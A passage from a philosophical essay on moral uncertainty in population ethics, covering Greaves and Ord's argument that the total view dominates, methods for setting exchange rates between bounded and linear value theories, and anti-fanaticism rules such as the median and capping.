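A tenfold error in any of the three inputs changes the first part tenfold, so the input we know least about matters most. Greaves and Ord give evidence only for the lifespan. Mammalian species typically last one to two million years, and the Earth should remain habitable for something over a billion. They consider a million years very conservative, since a 1% chance of lasting a billion years would by itself raise the expected lifespan to ten million and the ratio to 999. But MacAskill and colleagues, including Ord, illustrate their argument by assuming a one-in-ten chance that humanity lasts as long as a typical mammalian species, which they say gives an expected future population of 10 to 20 trillion. With 10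 trillion people, the ratio falls to about 13, and the total view needs a credence of 7%.

The cut in risk is harder to defend, because nobody knows how much a sacrifice of that size would lower the risk. If the cut were only one in ten million, the total view would be indifferent to the sacrifice, and if it were any smaller, both theories would reject the sacrifice. Another assumption is that present people live out their lives even if extinction follows. If extinction killed them instead, the person-affecting theory would give them some reason to avoid it, but removing a one-in-100,000 chance of losing a whole life would offset only 1% of the sacrifice.

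### Space settlement

The third case is the closest to the galactic comparisons of the earlier sections. People alive at some future date can make a sacrifice to send out missions that found civilisations on other planets, without affecting later life on Earth. On the total view, each settlement with good lives adds about the same amount of value. On the person-affecting theories, the loss is what the people who send the missions give up, whether they found one settlement or a million. Settlement can also be worse on the average view, but the settlers can't pull the average below their own level, however many of them there are. The loss is also limited on the variable-value views.

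Greaves and Ord suppose that people settle one in a million of the planets in our galaxy, or about 100,000. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years on average and has a tenth of the Earth's population and half its quality of life. Settling these planets reduces the quality of life on Earth by 10% for a century.

We can check the result by counting in Earth-centuries, each equal to the well-being of the Earth's whole population over 100 years. One settlement lasts 2,000 centuries, so it is worth 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 100 Earth-centuries. All the settlements together are worth ten million Earth-centuries, and the loss from the sacrifice is 0.1. The ratio of gain to loss is 100 million, as Greaves and Ord report, or 99,999,999 if we first subtract the loss from the gain.

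The number of settlements and how long they last matter most, because our estimates of each could be wrong by many powers of ten, while our estimate of the quality of life probably couldn't. Greaves and Ord overstate the case when they claim that the total view would still win, on any remotely reasonable credences, if there were only ten settlements and each lasted 1,000 years. Those settlements would be worth five Earth-centuries altogether, and the ratio would be 49. The total view would then need a credence of 2%, twice the minimum they suggest. The chance of success matters just as much. If the missions had a one-in-a-million chance of starting the whole cascade, the ratio would be 99 again.

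Their main figures are tiny compared with the scale of the reachable universe. One such settlement for each of 10^22 stars would multiply the ratio by 10^17.

Greaves and Ord also say that adding more people always improves the relative standing of the option that is better on the total view, so once the mixture ranks that option higher, further growth never reverses the ranking. This claim resembles Bell's one-switch rule, but it is false for some of the mixtures they consider. Suppose a world has 1,000 people with average well-being 50, and settlement would lower each person's well-being by 0.1. Each settlement has 1,000 people with well-being 25. The total view has a credence of one in 100,000 and variable value I has the rest, with g(n) = 1 − e^(−n/1,000), and both theories use the units above.

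| Settlements | Gain on variable value I | Gain on the total view | Gain on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 24,900 | 1.0 |
| 5 | −2.5 | 124,900 | −1.3 |
| 100 | −6.4 | 2,499,900 | 18.6 |

On this mixture, one settlement is better than none, none is better than five, and a hundred are better than none. On the variable-value view, the first settlement is good because the population is still small, but later ones make things worse by lowering average welfare. The total view still determines the ranking once there are enough settlements, so the main result holds. But someone with this mixture can't assume that a larger expansion is good because a small one is.

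### How a theory can escape

Greaves and Ord consider only theories that order all outcomes completely and without cycles, and that give ratios of differences in value. They also set aside theories on which an outcome's value depends on whether it is the actual one, though they expect that including these wouldn't change the result. They admit that excluding theories with incomplete or cyclic orderings is a fairly large restriction. It rules out several worked-out positions in population ethics, including Larry Temkin's, and they think a reasonable person should give such theories some credence. So the claim that any nonzero credence in the total view suffices applies to a person whose other theories all meet these conditions.

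Within those limits, a theory escapes only if the option favoured by the total view is worse on that theory by an amount that grows without limit. In the extinction case, the risky action would have to be better by a margin that grew without limit as the future population under threat grew. Greaves and Ord offer a deliberately absurd example, the Reverse Total View, on which each outcome's value is the negative of its value on the total view. They doubt that any serious theory meets the condition, with the partial exception of critical-level views that set the level high enough for a vast population of mediocre lives to be very bad.

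To keep the total view from prevailing at large scales, a rival view's opposing value must grow at least as fast as the total view's, not just without limit. Suppose adding n people is worth n on the total view and −√n on a rival. With 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the rival, the total view prevails once n exceeds 9,801.

### The Effective Repugnant Conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which Derek Parfit drew from it in 1984. According to this conclusion, for any population, however large and happy, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Most people find this very hard to believe. Greaves and Ord consider a counterpart, the Effective Repugnant Conclusion, in which "better" means ranked higher by a person's effective axiology. Someone might be 99% sure that the original conclusion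 is false and still have to act as though it were true.

Suppose world A has ten billion people at well-being 100, and everyone in world Z has well-being 0.01. On the total view, Z is better once its population exceeds 100 trillion. Now suppose we have 99% credence in the average view and 1% in the total view. If one point of average well-being counts the same as one point in a single life, Z needs only about a million more people to rank above A than it does on the total view. We could favour the average view more by counting a point of average well-being as equal to a point for each of A's ten billion people. Z would still rank above A once its population exceeded about 10^16, which is 100 times the total view's threshold.

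Greaves and Ord make three comments. The first is that, strictly speaking, the method implies only a weaker conclusion, in which the lives in Z are barely above an effective critical level that depends on the person's credences. They doubt this will satisfy many critics, since the level is close to zero for anyone who prefers the total view to other critical-level views.

Their second comment is that the effective conclusion is more plausible than the original. On most rival theories A is only modestly better than Z, whereas on the total view a large enough Z is enormously better than A. A person may therefore have reason to act on the conclusion while thinking it false. This point is weaker than it seems, because calling A "modestly" better assumes that the theories share a common scale. On the average view, a drop from blissful lives to lives barely worth living is close to the largest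 loss possible without anyone's life becoming bad.

Finally, they warn that uncertainty about real population sizes does not solve the problem, because the Repugnant Conclusion concerns arbitrarily large populations. A defender of the method can say that overpowering may not happen in actual decisions about extinction or settlement, especially if she scales the theories by how widely their values spread.

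### Whether the result counts against the method

Someone who finds these implications absurd may conclude that adding up value across theories is a mistake. Greaves and Ord think this is sometimes the right response. If a person is more than 99.9999% sure that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely bad, a tiny credence that it is very good shouldn't determine her decisions, however good it would be if that were true. They compare this with Pascal's Mugging, a case they adapt from Nick Bostrom. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any finite reward you name. You surely have some tiny credence that he is telling the truth, so if the reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the highest expected value.

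Few people would give up expected value because of the mugger. Expected value explains well why a homeowner buys building insurance when the chance of ever making a claim is well under 1%. Greaves and Ord therefore look for a repair that changes the verdict only when tiny probabilities are combined with enormous stakes. They think their three cases are more like insurance, because a reasonable credence in the total view isn't tiny and the recommendations aren't repugnant. Most people already think that extinction would be very bad and that settling space would be at worst neutral. The Effective Repugnant Conclusion is closer to the mugging, because it follows from any nonzero credence in the total view and most people find it repugnant. Greaves and Ord accept that it may be a reason to modify the method, but not that the modification would also change the verdict in ordinary cases.

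Greaves and Ord don't claim to have refuted a reader who rejects the method because of the ordinary cases as well. They call that reaction "not unreasonable" in substance, but ask what would replace the method. Earlier writers had shown that a theory with infinite stakes overpowers its rivals. A critic could blame that result on the infinities, but in Greaves and Ord's cases all the stakes are finite.

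MacAskill and colleagues defend the method more firmly. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. That possibility would have dominated any calculation about whether to go ahead, but nobody would have inferred that the destruction of the planet must be less bad if Teller was right. They argue that high stakes on a moral theory are likewise no reason to scale the theory down. The comparison works once the theories share a scale. The physical hypotheses in Teller's case do, because the loss of the planet is equally bad whichever is true, but the average and total views have no common scale to start from.

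The mixture of bounded and linear views passes one of Greaves and Ord's two tests, because a 1% credence in the linear view is well within the range of probabilities that people insure against. But with small-scale agreement and k equal to one star system, the same person should prefer the 0.001% gamble on a near-best future, worth at least 9 × 10^14 on her mixture, to a guarantee of common-sense utopia, worth about 0.64. The mixture fails the other test because few people who prefer the guarantee prefer it only mildly.

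## Choosing the exchange rate between the two views

Suppose a person gives the linear view 1% credence and 10^22 star systems are within reach. If the exchange rate λ is 1, a civilisation that satisfies the bounded view and then stops achieves about 10^−20 of the possible value. If λ is 10^−22, it achieves 99%.

The exchange rate affects this share only through the product λN, which is the linear value of using everything within reach divided by the bounded view's ceiling. The small civilisation has more than half of the achievable value if λN is below (1 − p)/p. Raising p, the credence in the linear view, from 1% to 50% lowers this threshold from 99 to 1, while the proposals for setting λ differ by a factor of 10^22.

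| λ | λN | Small civilisation's share, p = 1% | Small civilisation's share, p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^22 | 10^−20 | 10^−22 |
| 10^−10 | 10^12 | 10^−10 | 10^−12 |
| 10^−20 | 100 | 49.7% | 1% |
| 10^−22 | 1 | 99% | 50% |

Neither view determines λ, because the unit of each view's scale is arbitrary. Greaves and Ord describe several ways to choose a value: comparing what the views are about, comparing the shapes of their value functions, or holding that each precise version of a view already has stakes on a universal scale.

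### Agreement about small amounts

A comparison by content starts from a set of options for which two theories give the same ratios of value differences, and assumes that the differences are also the same size on both theories. Small-scale agreement applies this idea to the bounded and linear views. On both views, two new flourishing towns are almost exactly twice as good as one, so it is natural to think that a town has the same value on both and that the views diverge only at the scale of billions of star systems. This gives λ = 1, and the linear view dominates.

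But the bounded curve is almost straight over every short stretch, not just near the start. When a civilisation already has twenty star systems, two more towns are still twice as good as one on both views. If we set λ so that an extra town has the same value on both views at that size, λ is e^(−20), or about 2 × 10^−9. If we match them at 51 star systems instead, λ is about 10^−22.

MacAskill and colleagues found the same difficulty with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. In their example, a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years of life each. Both theories make treating both women twice as good as treating one, so we might set the exchange rate by assuming that the theories assign equal value to treating one woman. Suppose the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. If the women are 16, nine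 more years are worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. If they are 64, the figures are 9 and about 0.54. One prioritarian unit would then equal 9 utilitarian units if the women are 16 and about 17 if they are 64.

MacAskill and colleagues ask whether prioritarianism is utilitarianism with more concern for the worse off or with less concern for the better off. Similarly, the bounded view might be the linear view with less weight on later additions, in which case λ = 1, or with more weight on early ones, in which case λ is small. The first reading fits the usual motive for a ceiling better, because people who doubt that a billionth galaxy matters as much as the first don't normally think that the first matters more than a total utilitarian supposes. But someone could hold a bounded view because she thinks securing one good world matters far more than utilitarians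 allow, and she would have a reason to choose a smaller λ.

### Equal ranges

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) compares ways of scaling theories by the shape of their value functions. The aim is for theories with equal credence to have equal influence over a person's decisions. If she matches total and average utilitarianism at worlds with one person, total utilitarianism settles nearly every real choice, whereas average utilitarianism does if she matches them at worlds with 10^100 people. Either choice looks partisan, and one could similarly object that λ = 1 favours the linear view.

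The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation, which gives every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. He compared it to counting every voter's vote equally, however strongly the voters feel. Lockhart applied the rule separately to each choice, but we can apply it to all reachable futures at once. If we leave suffering aside, the worst future has a value of 0 on both views. The best has a value of almost exactly 1 on the bounded view and λN on the linear view. Equal ranges therefore require λ = 1/N, and the mixture becomes

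M(R) = (1 − p)(1 − e^(−R)) + p(R/N).

The best possible future now has a value of 1, and a future that satisfies the bounded view but uses a negligible part of the universe has a value of 1 − p. If p is below one half, such a future is mostly great, so mostly great futures are no longer a narrow target, provided that surviving civilisations usually satisfy the bounded view. If p is above one half, a civilisation must also achieve (p − ½)/p of the best linear value, which is one sixth at p = 60% and four ninths at p = 90%.

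At p = 1%, the linear part still supplies most of the value of each new star system after about the 55th, but all those systems together add only 1% to the value of the best future.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate a weakness of range normalisation with the case of Sophie. She has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalisation gives both theories the same range, so lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie therefore must not lie, even if her credence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%.

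The absolutist theory has this power because it places nearly all options at one end of its range or the other. A bounded view can do the same with futures, since most may involve either early extinction or a civilisation large enough to come near the ceiling. On the linear view, nearly all futures are close to zero and a few are enormously better. Setting the ranges equal therefore favours the bounded view for much the same reason that it favours Sophie's absolutism.

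### Equal variances

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to give theories equal variance, the average squared distance of a theory's values from their mean. This makes λ depend on a prior distribution over outcomes. Suppose half of all futures end in extinction, a fraction c fill the reachable universe, and the rest satisfy the bounded view but stay small. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is then 0.5 for the bounded values and λN√(c(1 − c)) for the linear values.

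If c is one quarter, λN is about 1.2, close to the result of equal ranges. If c is one in a million, λN is 500, and at p = 1% the small future has only 17% of the achievable value. At that credence, the dividing line is at a c of about one in 39,000. For λ to equal 1, c would have to be about one in 4 × 10^44. Variance normalisation therefore usually falls between the other two methods, and a person's prior determines whether the target is narrow.

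The case for equal variance is open to dispute because one of its main arguments depends on how we measure distance. The argument treats each value function as a point in space and uses its distance from a function that gives every option the same value. Ordinary straight-line distance leads to equal variance, but defining distance as the largest difference on any one option leads to equal ranges. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think ordinary distance is more natural, though they admit that it isn't obviously correct here. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator on this work, says that the work failed in a certain sense.

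### Three views, one table

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the problem with three utilitarian views, each with a credence of one third.

| Future | Unbounded | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average for common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533. A guaranteed common-sense utopia is therefore as good as a 53.3% chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise, so it counts as mostly great. The 0.0001 stands in for a tiny number, and using 10^−22 instead would hardly change the average.

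Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is 1 on every view. For the linear view, this means setting λ = 1/N. They call the choice "entirely arbitrary", and the result is sensitive to it. If the gap on the unbounded view were slightly more than 1.2 times the gap on the others, common-sense utopia would fall below one half.

They list other gaps that we could make equal, and we can work out the results from the table. From the worst future to the best, the ceiling-only view has a range of 10,001 and the others have a range of 2. Making the ranges equal therefore divides every ceiling-only value by about 5,000. The ceiling-only view is one of the two that favour common-sense utopia, and it now has little effect, so common-sense utopia's share of the best future's value falls to 0.40. Equalising the gap between the worst future and extinction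 also gives 0.40.

Moorhouse and MacAskill then try comparing the views in pairs, starting with the unbounded view and the ceiling-only view. On both views, bad things count in proportion to their amount. The two views rank options the same way in every choice that involves only bads, so it seems reasonable to suppose that any given bad is equally bad on both. In support, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine lowering the ceiling further and further. The ceiling-only view then approaches strict negative utilitarianism, on which only bads matter. They think it plausible that any given bad is equally bad on utilitarianism and strict negative utilitarianism.

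Next they compare the two bounded views, which agree about every choice between futures no worse than extinction. A person's reasons for placing the ceiling at a certain height apply to both views, so the ceiling should have the same value on both. This puts the unbounded view on the same scale as the view with a ceiling and a floor, because both have now been compared with the view that has only a ceiling.

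In the table, this method multiplies the unbounded column by 10,000, so that the worst future has the same value there as on the ceiling-only view. The best future is then worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1 on each of the others. Common-sense utopia is worth 1 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the others. Its total value is 2.6/10,002 of the best future's, or about 0.00026, which is roughly two thousand times lower than with the first method.

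If the first small goods and bads count equally on the ceiling-only view, as they do on the linear one, the pairwise method leads back to small-scale agreement, with λ = 1. If the first bads count ten times as heavily as the first goods on the ceiling-only view, λ = 10. The method's advantage over matching the linear and bounded views directly is that each pair agrees exactly over a whole class of outcomes, whereas the linear view and an exponential curve never agree exactly over any range.

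Even exact agreement about ratios doesn't prove agreement about size, so the argument relies on the judgement about negative utilitarianism. Someone might think that suffering is worse on that theory than utilitarians believe, which would lower λ. But at p = 1%, they would have to think it about 10^20 times worse before a satisfied-but-small future became mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that, under the best variance-based and pairwise methods, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones. They infer that unbounded views should have more effect on choices among good futures, but they are reluctant to draw strong conclusions because the choice of method can reverse the ranking of a cautious and an ambitious option. A larger gap also isn't always large enough. At p = 1%, it must be 99 times larger, which it easily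 is under the pairwise method but is only on some priors under variance normalisation.

### News about the size of the universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main objection to range normalisation is that it implies an absurd response to discoveries in astronomy. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to appreciate that the affectable universe is over a billion times larger than people had thought. If λ = 1/N, people should have responded by cutting the linear view's weight by a factor of over a billion, even in choices between options whose size they already knew.

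Suppose a civilisation has a hundred secure star systems and could add a million more nearby, at some risk of losing everything. Someone with 50% credence in each view believes that the Milky Way, with 200 billion stars, is all there is. If she gives the two views equal ranges of value, she should accept a risk of up to about five in a million. She then learns that 20 billion such galaxies are within reach. The project hasn't changed, but she should now accept a risk of no more than about one in four million billion.

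A defender can reply that λ should not depend on the latest estimate of N. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use a person's *fundamental prior*, which does not change as she learns about the world. Their broad version of range normalisation averages the range over all the sets of options she might face, weighted by this prior. For the linear view, λ becomes one divided by the expected size of the reachable universe under this prior, so new astronomical observations do not change it.

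This answers the objection but weakens the result that made range normalisation interesting. Suppose the prior gives a 99% chance that the universe has one galaxy and a 1% chance that it has 20 billion. The expected number of star systems is about 4 × 10^19, a hundredth of the number in the larger universe. If we turn out to live in the larger universe, λN is about 100. At p = 1%, the satisfied-but-small future then has just under half of the achievable value instead of 99%. If the prior leaves any chance of infinite reachable resources, the expected range is infinite and the method gives no usable λ above zero.

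Another defence treats range normalisation as a fair compromise between theories, with no claim about how their values really compare. A voter who comes to care a billion times more about an election still has one vote. Similarly, a smaller λ would keep the linear view's influence constant as its stakes grew, without implying that a star system matters less on that view. MacAskill and colleagues grant that nobody can be unfair to a theory, but they treat this as an objection only to using such a rule to say how theories really compare. When theories have no common scale, they too want each theory's influence to match its credence, though they would equalise variances instead of ranges. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise the practical problem that, if the scale changes with the evidence, a person may have to choose an option knowing that she will later wish she had chosen another.

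The defender can also say that other methods have the same fault to some degree. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that, within a broad class of methods, only those that let one theory dictate the ranking are independent of irrelevant alternatives. With any other method in the class, adding an option that nobody will choose can change the ranking of the rest. So range normalisation isn't unusual in responding to distant possibilities, but a billionfold response is hard to accept. Small-scale agreement avoids it by setting λ from a judgement about what the theories value, regardless of which options are available.

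### Prizes that depend on which view is true

Some people defend the dominance of unbounded views by imagining prizes you receive only if a particular theory of value is true. Suppose you are 50% confident that value has a ceiling. Ticket A gives you 50,000 units if it does. Ticket B gives you ten billion units if it doesn't. B seems better, since it is hard to see why a distant ceiling should affect how much a fixed amount of value matters. Ticket C gives you a one-in-10^100 chance of infinite value if there is no ceiling. If you maximise expected value and there is no ceiling, C is better than B. By transitivity, C is also better than A.

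Preferring B to A already assumes an exchange rate. If the units are resources and A's prize is still on the straight part of the bounded curve, B is better only when λ is above 1 in 200,000. Someone who uses equal ranges, with λ = 10^−22, will choose A. If the units are instead value on a common scale, the argument assumes the scale it needs to justify.

A critic can go further and deny that value comes in units. We can count apples, and an apple is the same thing whether or not their number is limited, but people judge the importance of an action or the excellence of a life without adding up pieces of it. The critic can also object that even if each theory has its own numbers, a 5 on one may not mean the same as a 5 on another. The first objection is too strong for views that satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The second is correct, since no ranking of gambles within a single view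 can determine the exchange rate λ.

The argument can work without units if we describe the prizes concretely. Suppose we give the two views equal credence and must choose between 10,000 happy people if the bounded view is true and ten trillion happy people if the linear view is true. Most people would probably choose the second prize. If a star system supports a hundred billion people, anyone who prefers the second prize must have a λ above 10^−9. This makes λN more than ten trillion, which is more than enough for the linear part to dominate at p = 1%. If we instead gave the two views equal ranges, the 10,000 people under the bounded view would count for ten trillion times as much as the ten trillion people under the linear view.

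This is a serious drawback of range normalisation, though the intuition may not be about λ. When we compare the two crowds, we may be applying our own single idea of how much people matter and forgetting that each prize comes with a different theory of value. A person who tries to keep the theories separate may find that she has no view about which prize is better. If so, she has no λ and can't form the mixture.

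Ticket C proves less about the narrow target. For any λ above zero, a large enough linear prize beats every bounded one, but the largest linear prize in our universe is N. With λ = 1/N, that prize only equals the bounded view's maximum.

### Doubt about the exchange rate itself

Someone who finds several of these methods plausible might try to average the values of λ they give. Suppose she is 1% confident that λ is 1 and 99% confident that it is 10^−22. Her average λ is about 0.01, so the linear view easily dominates.

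But she could also fix the linear view's unit and average over the possible values of the bounded view's unit. That unit is worth 1 if λ = 1 and 10^22 if λ = 10^−22, so the average is about 10^22. Converting this back gives a λ of about 10^−22, at which the small future keeps 99% of the achievable value. Both calculations use the same credences and differ only in which view's unit stays fixed.

She can resolve the conflict with the universal-scale approach that Greaves and Ord describe. Each view comes in many versions, which agree about all ratios but differ in their absolute stakes. She spreads her credence among these versions and averages their absolute stakes, so she no longer has to choose a unit to hold fixed. But she must give very little credence to what Greaves and Ord call "hysterical" versions, on which everything matters a million times more than usual, or they will dominate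 the average.

Greaves and Ord also mention the possibility that each person must choose a standard of comparison, but may reasonably choose from a wide range. Two people with the same credences could then disagree about whether a small utopia achieves almost everything or almost nothing, without either being mistaken.

### Influence in larger worlds

A footnote in MacAskill's collected edition suggests a way to resist the claim that more is at stake on the linear view. If each view had a delegate, and the delegates bargained before anyone knew what the universe was like, the linear view's delegate would most want influence in universes where people could create far more value than in ours. She might give up nearly all her influence in our universe to get it.

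Suppose two universes are equally likely, one with 10^22 reachable star systems and the other with 10^30, and the linear delegate starts with 1% of the influence in each. Suppose also that value is proportional to influence. The linear delegate offers her whole 1% in the smaller universe for an extra 0.9% in the larger, which she values about a hundred million times as much. The bounded delegate accepts because her view can reach its ceiling in either universe, so she values influence equally in both and gains 1% for 0.9%. If our universe turns out to be the smaller one, the linear view has no influence here.

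This bargain works only if the larger universes are likely enough. If the one with 10^30 systems had only a one-in-a-trillion chance, complete control of it would compensate the linear delegate for giving up no more than about a hundredth of her influence in the smaller one. The larger universes must also contain more that people could affect. An infinite universe in which nobody could reach more than 20 billion galaxies would offer the delegate nothing extra.

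The bargain also has to bind people who never made it. We already know roughly how much is within reach, and a person who now gives some credence to the linear view gains nothing in other universes by ignoring it in this one. She needs a reason to honour terms that delegates would have agreed to without that knowledge. If she has such a reason, what astronomers learned in the 1920s should have increased the linear view's influence, because it showed that our universe was one of the larger possibilities.

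She also can't be certain that 10^22 star systems is the limit. If future physics might open up vastly more resources, our universe may be one of those in which the linear delegate traded for influence. She would then have little say over how people use the galaxies we know about, but a lot of say over whether they look for resources beyond them.

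## Rules that do not add up value across theories

The linear part takes over because the mixture adds the values that different theories give to the same option. Someone who dislikes the result could keep her credences and combine the theories in another way. We can compare the alternatives using the earlier choice between guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of filling the reachable universe and using it well, and otherwise ends in extinction. The person choosing has 99% credence in the bounded view and 1% in the linear view. The two views agree at small scales, and the saturation scale is one star system.

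| Option | Expected value, bounded view (99%) | Expected value, linear view (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | 0.632 | 1 |
| Gamble | 0.00001 | 10^17 |

The weighted sum is about 0.636 for the guarantee and 10^15 for the gamble.

### Acting on a single theory

The simplest alternative, known as My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever theory has the highest credence. Here that is the bounded view, so she takes the guarantee.

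Greaves and Ord have three objections to this rule. The most relevant here is that it needs a privileged way of counting theories, and there may not be one. The bounded view is a family of views with different saturation scales. If she divides her 99% evenly among 200 possible scales, each version has a credence of 0.495%. The linear view, at 1%, becomes her favourite theory, and she should take the gamble. If she then divides the linear view according to different accounts of well-being, a bounded version may become her favourite again, even though her opinions about value haven't changed.

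Another objection is that if a person's favourite theory has only 10% credence, the rule can favour an option that she is 90% sure is much worse than some alternative. Greaves and Ord also object that the rule gives her no reason to find out what the other theories imply, even when they are nearly as credible as her favourite. She acts the same at 51% credence in the bounded view as at 99%, but at 49%, with the rest in the linear view, she would trade common-sense utopia for a one-in-10^21 chance of filling the universe.

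Under one variant, a person should act on the theory she believes outright. Someone who is 99% sure that value has a ceiling may well believe outright that it does, but she is unlikely to believe any exact formula for value. Greaves and Ord point out that the variant then gives her no guidance. They are equally dissatisfied with the proposal that she should follow the true theory, since she doesn't know which theory that is.

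### Maximin, the trimmed mean and the median

Other rules use every theory but limit the influence of extreme values. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) test three of them in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, using the example of a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One room contains a collapsed person, and the other has a 50% chance of containing four people. Utilitarianism, with 99% credence, gives the four-person room a value of −1 and the one-person room −2. A duty-based theory with 1% credence gives them −10,000 and −1,000, because the robot can see that the collapsed person is in immediate danger. The credence-weighted sums are −100.99 for the four-person room and −11.98 for the one-person room, so a robot that maximizes the sum follows the theory with only 1% credence and goes to the single person.

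Szabo and colleagues turn this complaint into a definition. For a level of credence k (unrelated to the saturation scale), a rule is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options we start with, we can add new theories with a total credence of at most k that alone determine the ranking of the options, even though the original theories rank them differently. They prove that adding up values is k-fanatical for every k, however small.

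Maximin ranks each option by the lowest value that any theory gives it. The lowest values are 0.632 for the guarantee and 0.00001 for the gamble, so maximin favours the guarantee. But maximin ignores credences, and Szabo and colleagues prove that it too is k-fanatical for every k. Suppose she gives a one-in-a-billion credence to a third theory, on which settling for one star system is a terrible betrayal of future people. If this theory gives the guarantee a value of −1,000 and the gamble a value of 0, maximin favours the gamble.

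The verdict also depends on where each theory's zero is set, which the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms leave open. If the linear view's zero is set at the best feasible future instead of at extinction, both options are worth about −10^22 on that view, and the gamble is worth slightly more. Maximin then favours the gamble without any third theory. A sum doesn't have this problem, because moving a theory's zero changes every option's total by the same amount.

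To calculate the trimmed mean, we rank the theories by the value they give an option, discard theories from each end up to a limit on the credence discarded there, and average the rest. With a limit of 10%, she discards the linear view and takes the guarantee. Szabo and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean is fanatical only for credences above its limit. But a small change in credence can then make an enormous difference. At 10% credence the linear view has no influence, while at 10.1% it stays in the average and the gamble is worth about 10^16.

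The choice of limit is hard to defend. A limit of one in a million would be the kind of narrow fix that Greaves and Ord want, but it wouldn't exclude a linear view in which she has 1% credence, so she would still take the gamble. To exclude that view, she would have to ignore moral risks as likely as many risks that people insure against.

Trimming as much as possible leaves the median. An option's score is then the value such that the theories on which it is worth more have at most half of the credence, and so do the theories on which it is worth less. With two theories, this is the value on the more credible one, so she takes the guarantee. The median is not fanatical at any credence below one half. It also avoids the counting problem of My Favourite Theory, because 200 versions of the bounded view still have 99% of the credence between them.

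The median can also be less sensitive to the exchange rate. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two policies. A safety-focused policy gives a 5% chance of the best feasible future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An upside-focused policy gives a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If we add up value across their three equally credible views, safety is far better when the gap between extinction and the best future is the same on every view. Under their pairwise method, the upside-focused policy is far better. The median favors safety on either scale, by 0.77 to 0.6, if we use their example values and take the worst feasible future as the dystopia.

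The drawback is that stakes hardly count. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that once a theory has more than half the credence, the median gives no weight to the others, however much is at stake on them. Suppose a bounded view reaches its ceiling exactly at one star system, and two futures are both at the ceiling. With 99% credence in this view, the median ranks them equally even if one is a billion times better on the linear view and no worse on any view. A rule that can't use the linear view even to break a tie is hard to accept. Szabo and colleagues favour moderate trimming as a compromise, but they don't say how much to trim.

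### Capping each theory's value

Another approach applies a bounded curve to each theory's values before averaging. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, uses the curve 100 × tanh(x/100), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. It is almost a straight line for small x and levels off at 100. In Baker's example, a moderate theory with a credence of 0.99999 gives two acts values of 10 and 5, and a fanatical theory gives them 5 and 1,000,000. Averaging the original values, weighted by credence, favours the second act by about 15 to 10. The curve reduces the fanatical theory's 1,000,000 to 100, and the average then favours the first act by about 9.97 to 5.

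The same cap doesn't help the person choosing between utopia and the gamble. The gamble's linear value of 10^17 becomes 100, and 1% of that is 1. The guarantee is worth only 0.636, so she should gamble unless the cap is below about 64.

The result also depends on when she applies the curve. In the calculation above, she first averages over the gamble's chances of success and then transforms the result. If she transforms the value of each outcome first, filling the universe is worth 100 on the linear view, a 0.001% chance of it is worth 0.001, and the gamble's total is about 0.00002. The guarantee is then better for any cap below about 6.4 million, so the order of the two steps changes the critical cap by a factor of 100,000.

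For certain futures the order doesn't matter, and the cap plays the role that λN plays in the uncapped sum. At 1% credence in the linear view, a civilisation that satisfies the bounded view and stops has more than half of the achievable value only if the cap is below about 99. With a cap of 100 its share is just under half, and with a cap of a million it is about 0.01%. One advantage of capping is that discovering more galaxies can't raise the linear part's maximum contribution. But she needs a reason to set the cap at 50 instead of 50 million, and her reasons for thinking value might be linear don't provide one.

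One of Baker's two objections to capping is that it hides large differences in stakes once values are near the cap. Suppose we have 49% credence in a theory on which the first of two acts is better by 100,000, and 51% in a theory on which the second is better by 10,000. After capping, each difference is about 100, so the second act wins by about 51 to 49 when the differences are weighted by credence. It seems the first act should win, because the theory that favors it is almost as credible and implies stakes ten times as high.

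The other objection is that someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether to cap. Suppose she has 99% credence in a rule with a cap of 50, on which the guarantee scores about 0.636 and the gamble 0.5, and 1% credence in the uncapped rule, on which the gamble scores 10^15. If she also weights these scores by her credences and adds them up, the gamble's total is about 10^13, so the 1% credence again determines her choice.

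She doesn't have to add up at this second level. Baker observes that there is no accepted theory for such choices yet, so no practical conclusion follows. She could hold that a person who is unsure which decision theory is right should simply follow the right one. But then she needs to explain why a person who is unsure about value shouldn't likewise follow the true axiology. If she should, she had no reason to form the mixture. Baker leaves this position open for others to develop.

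### Using desires instead of values

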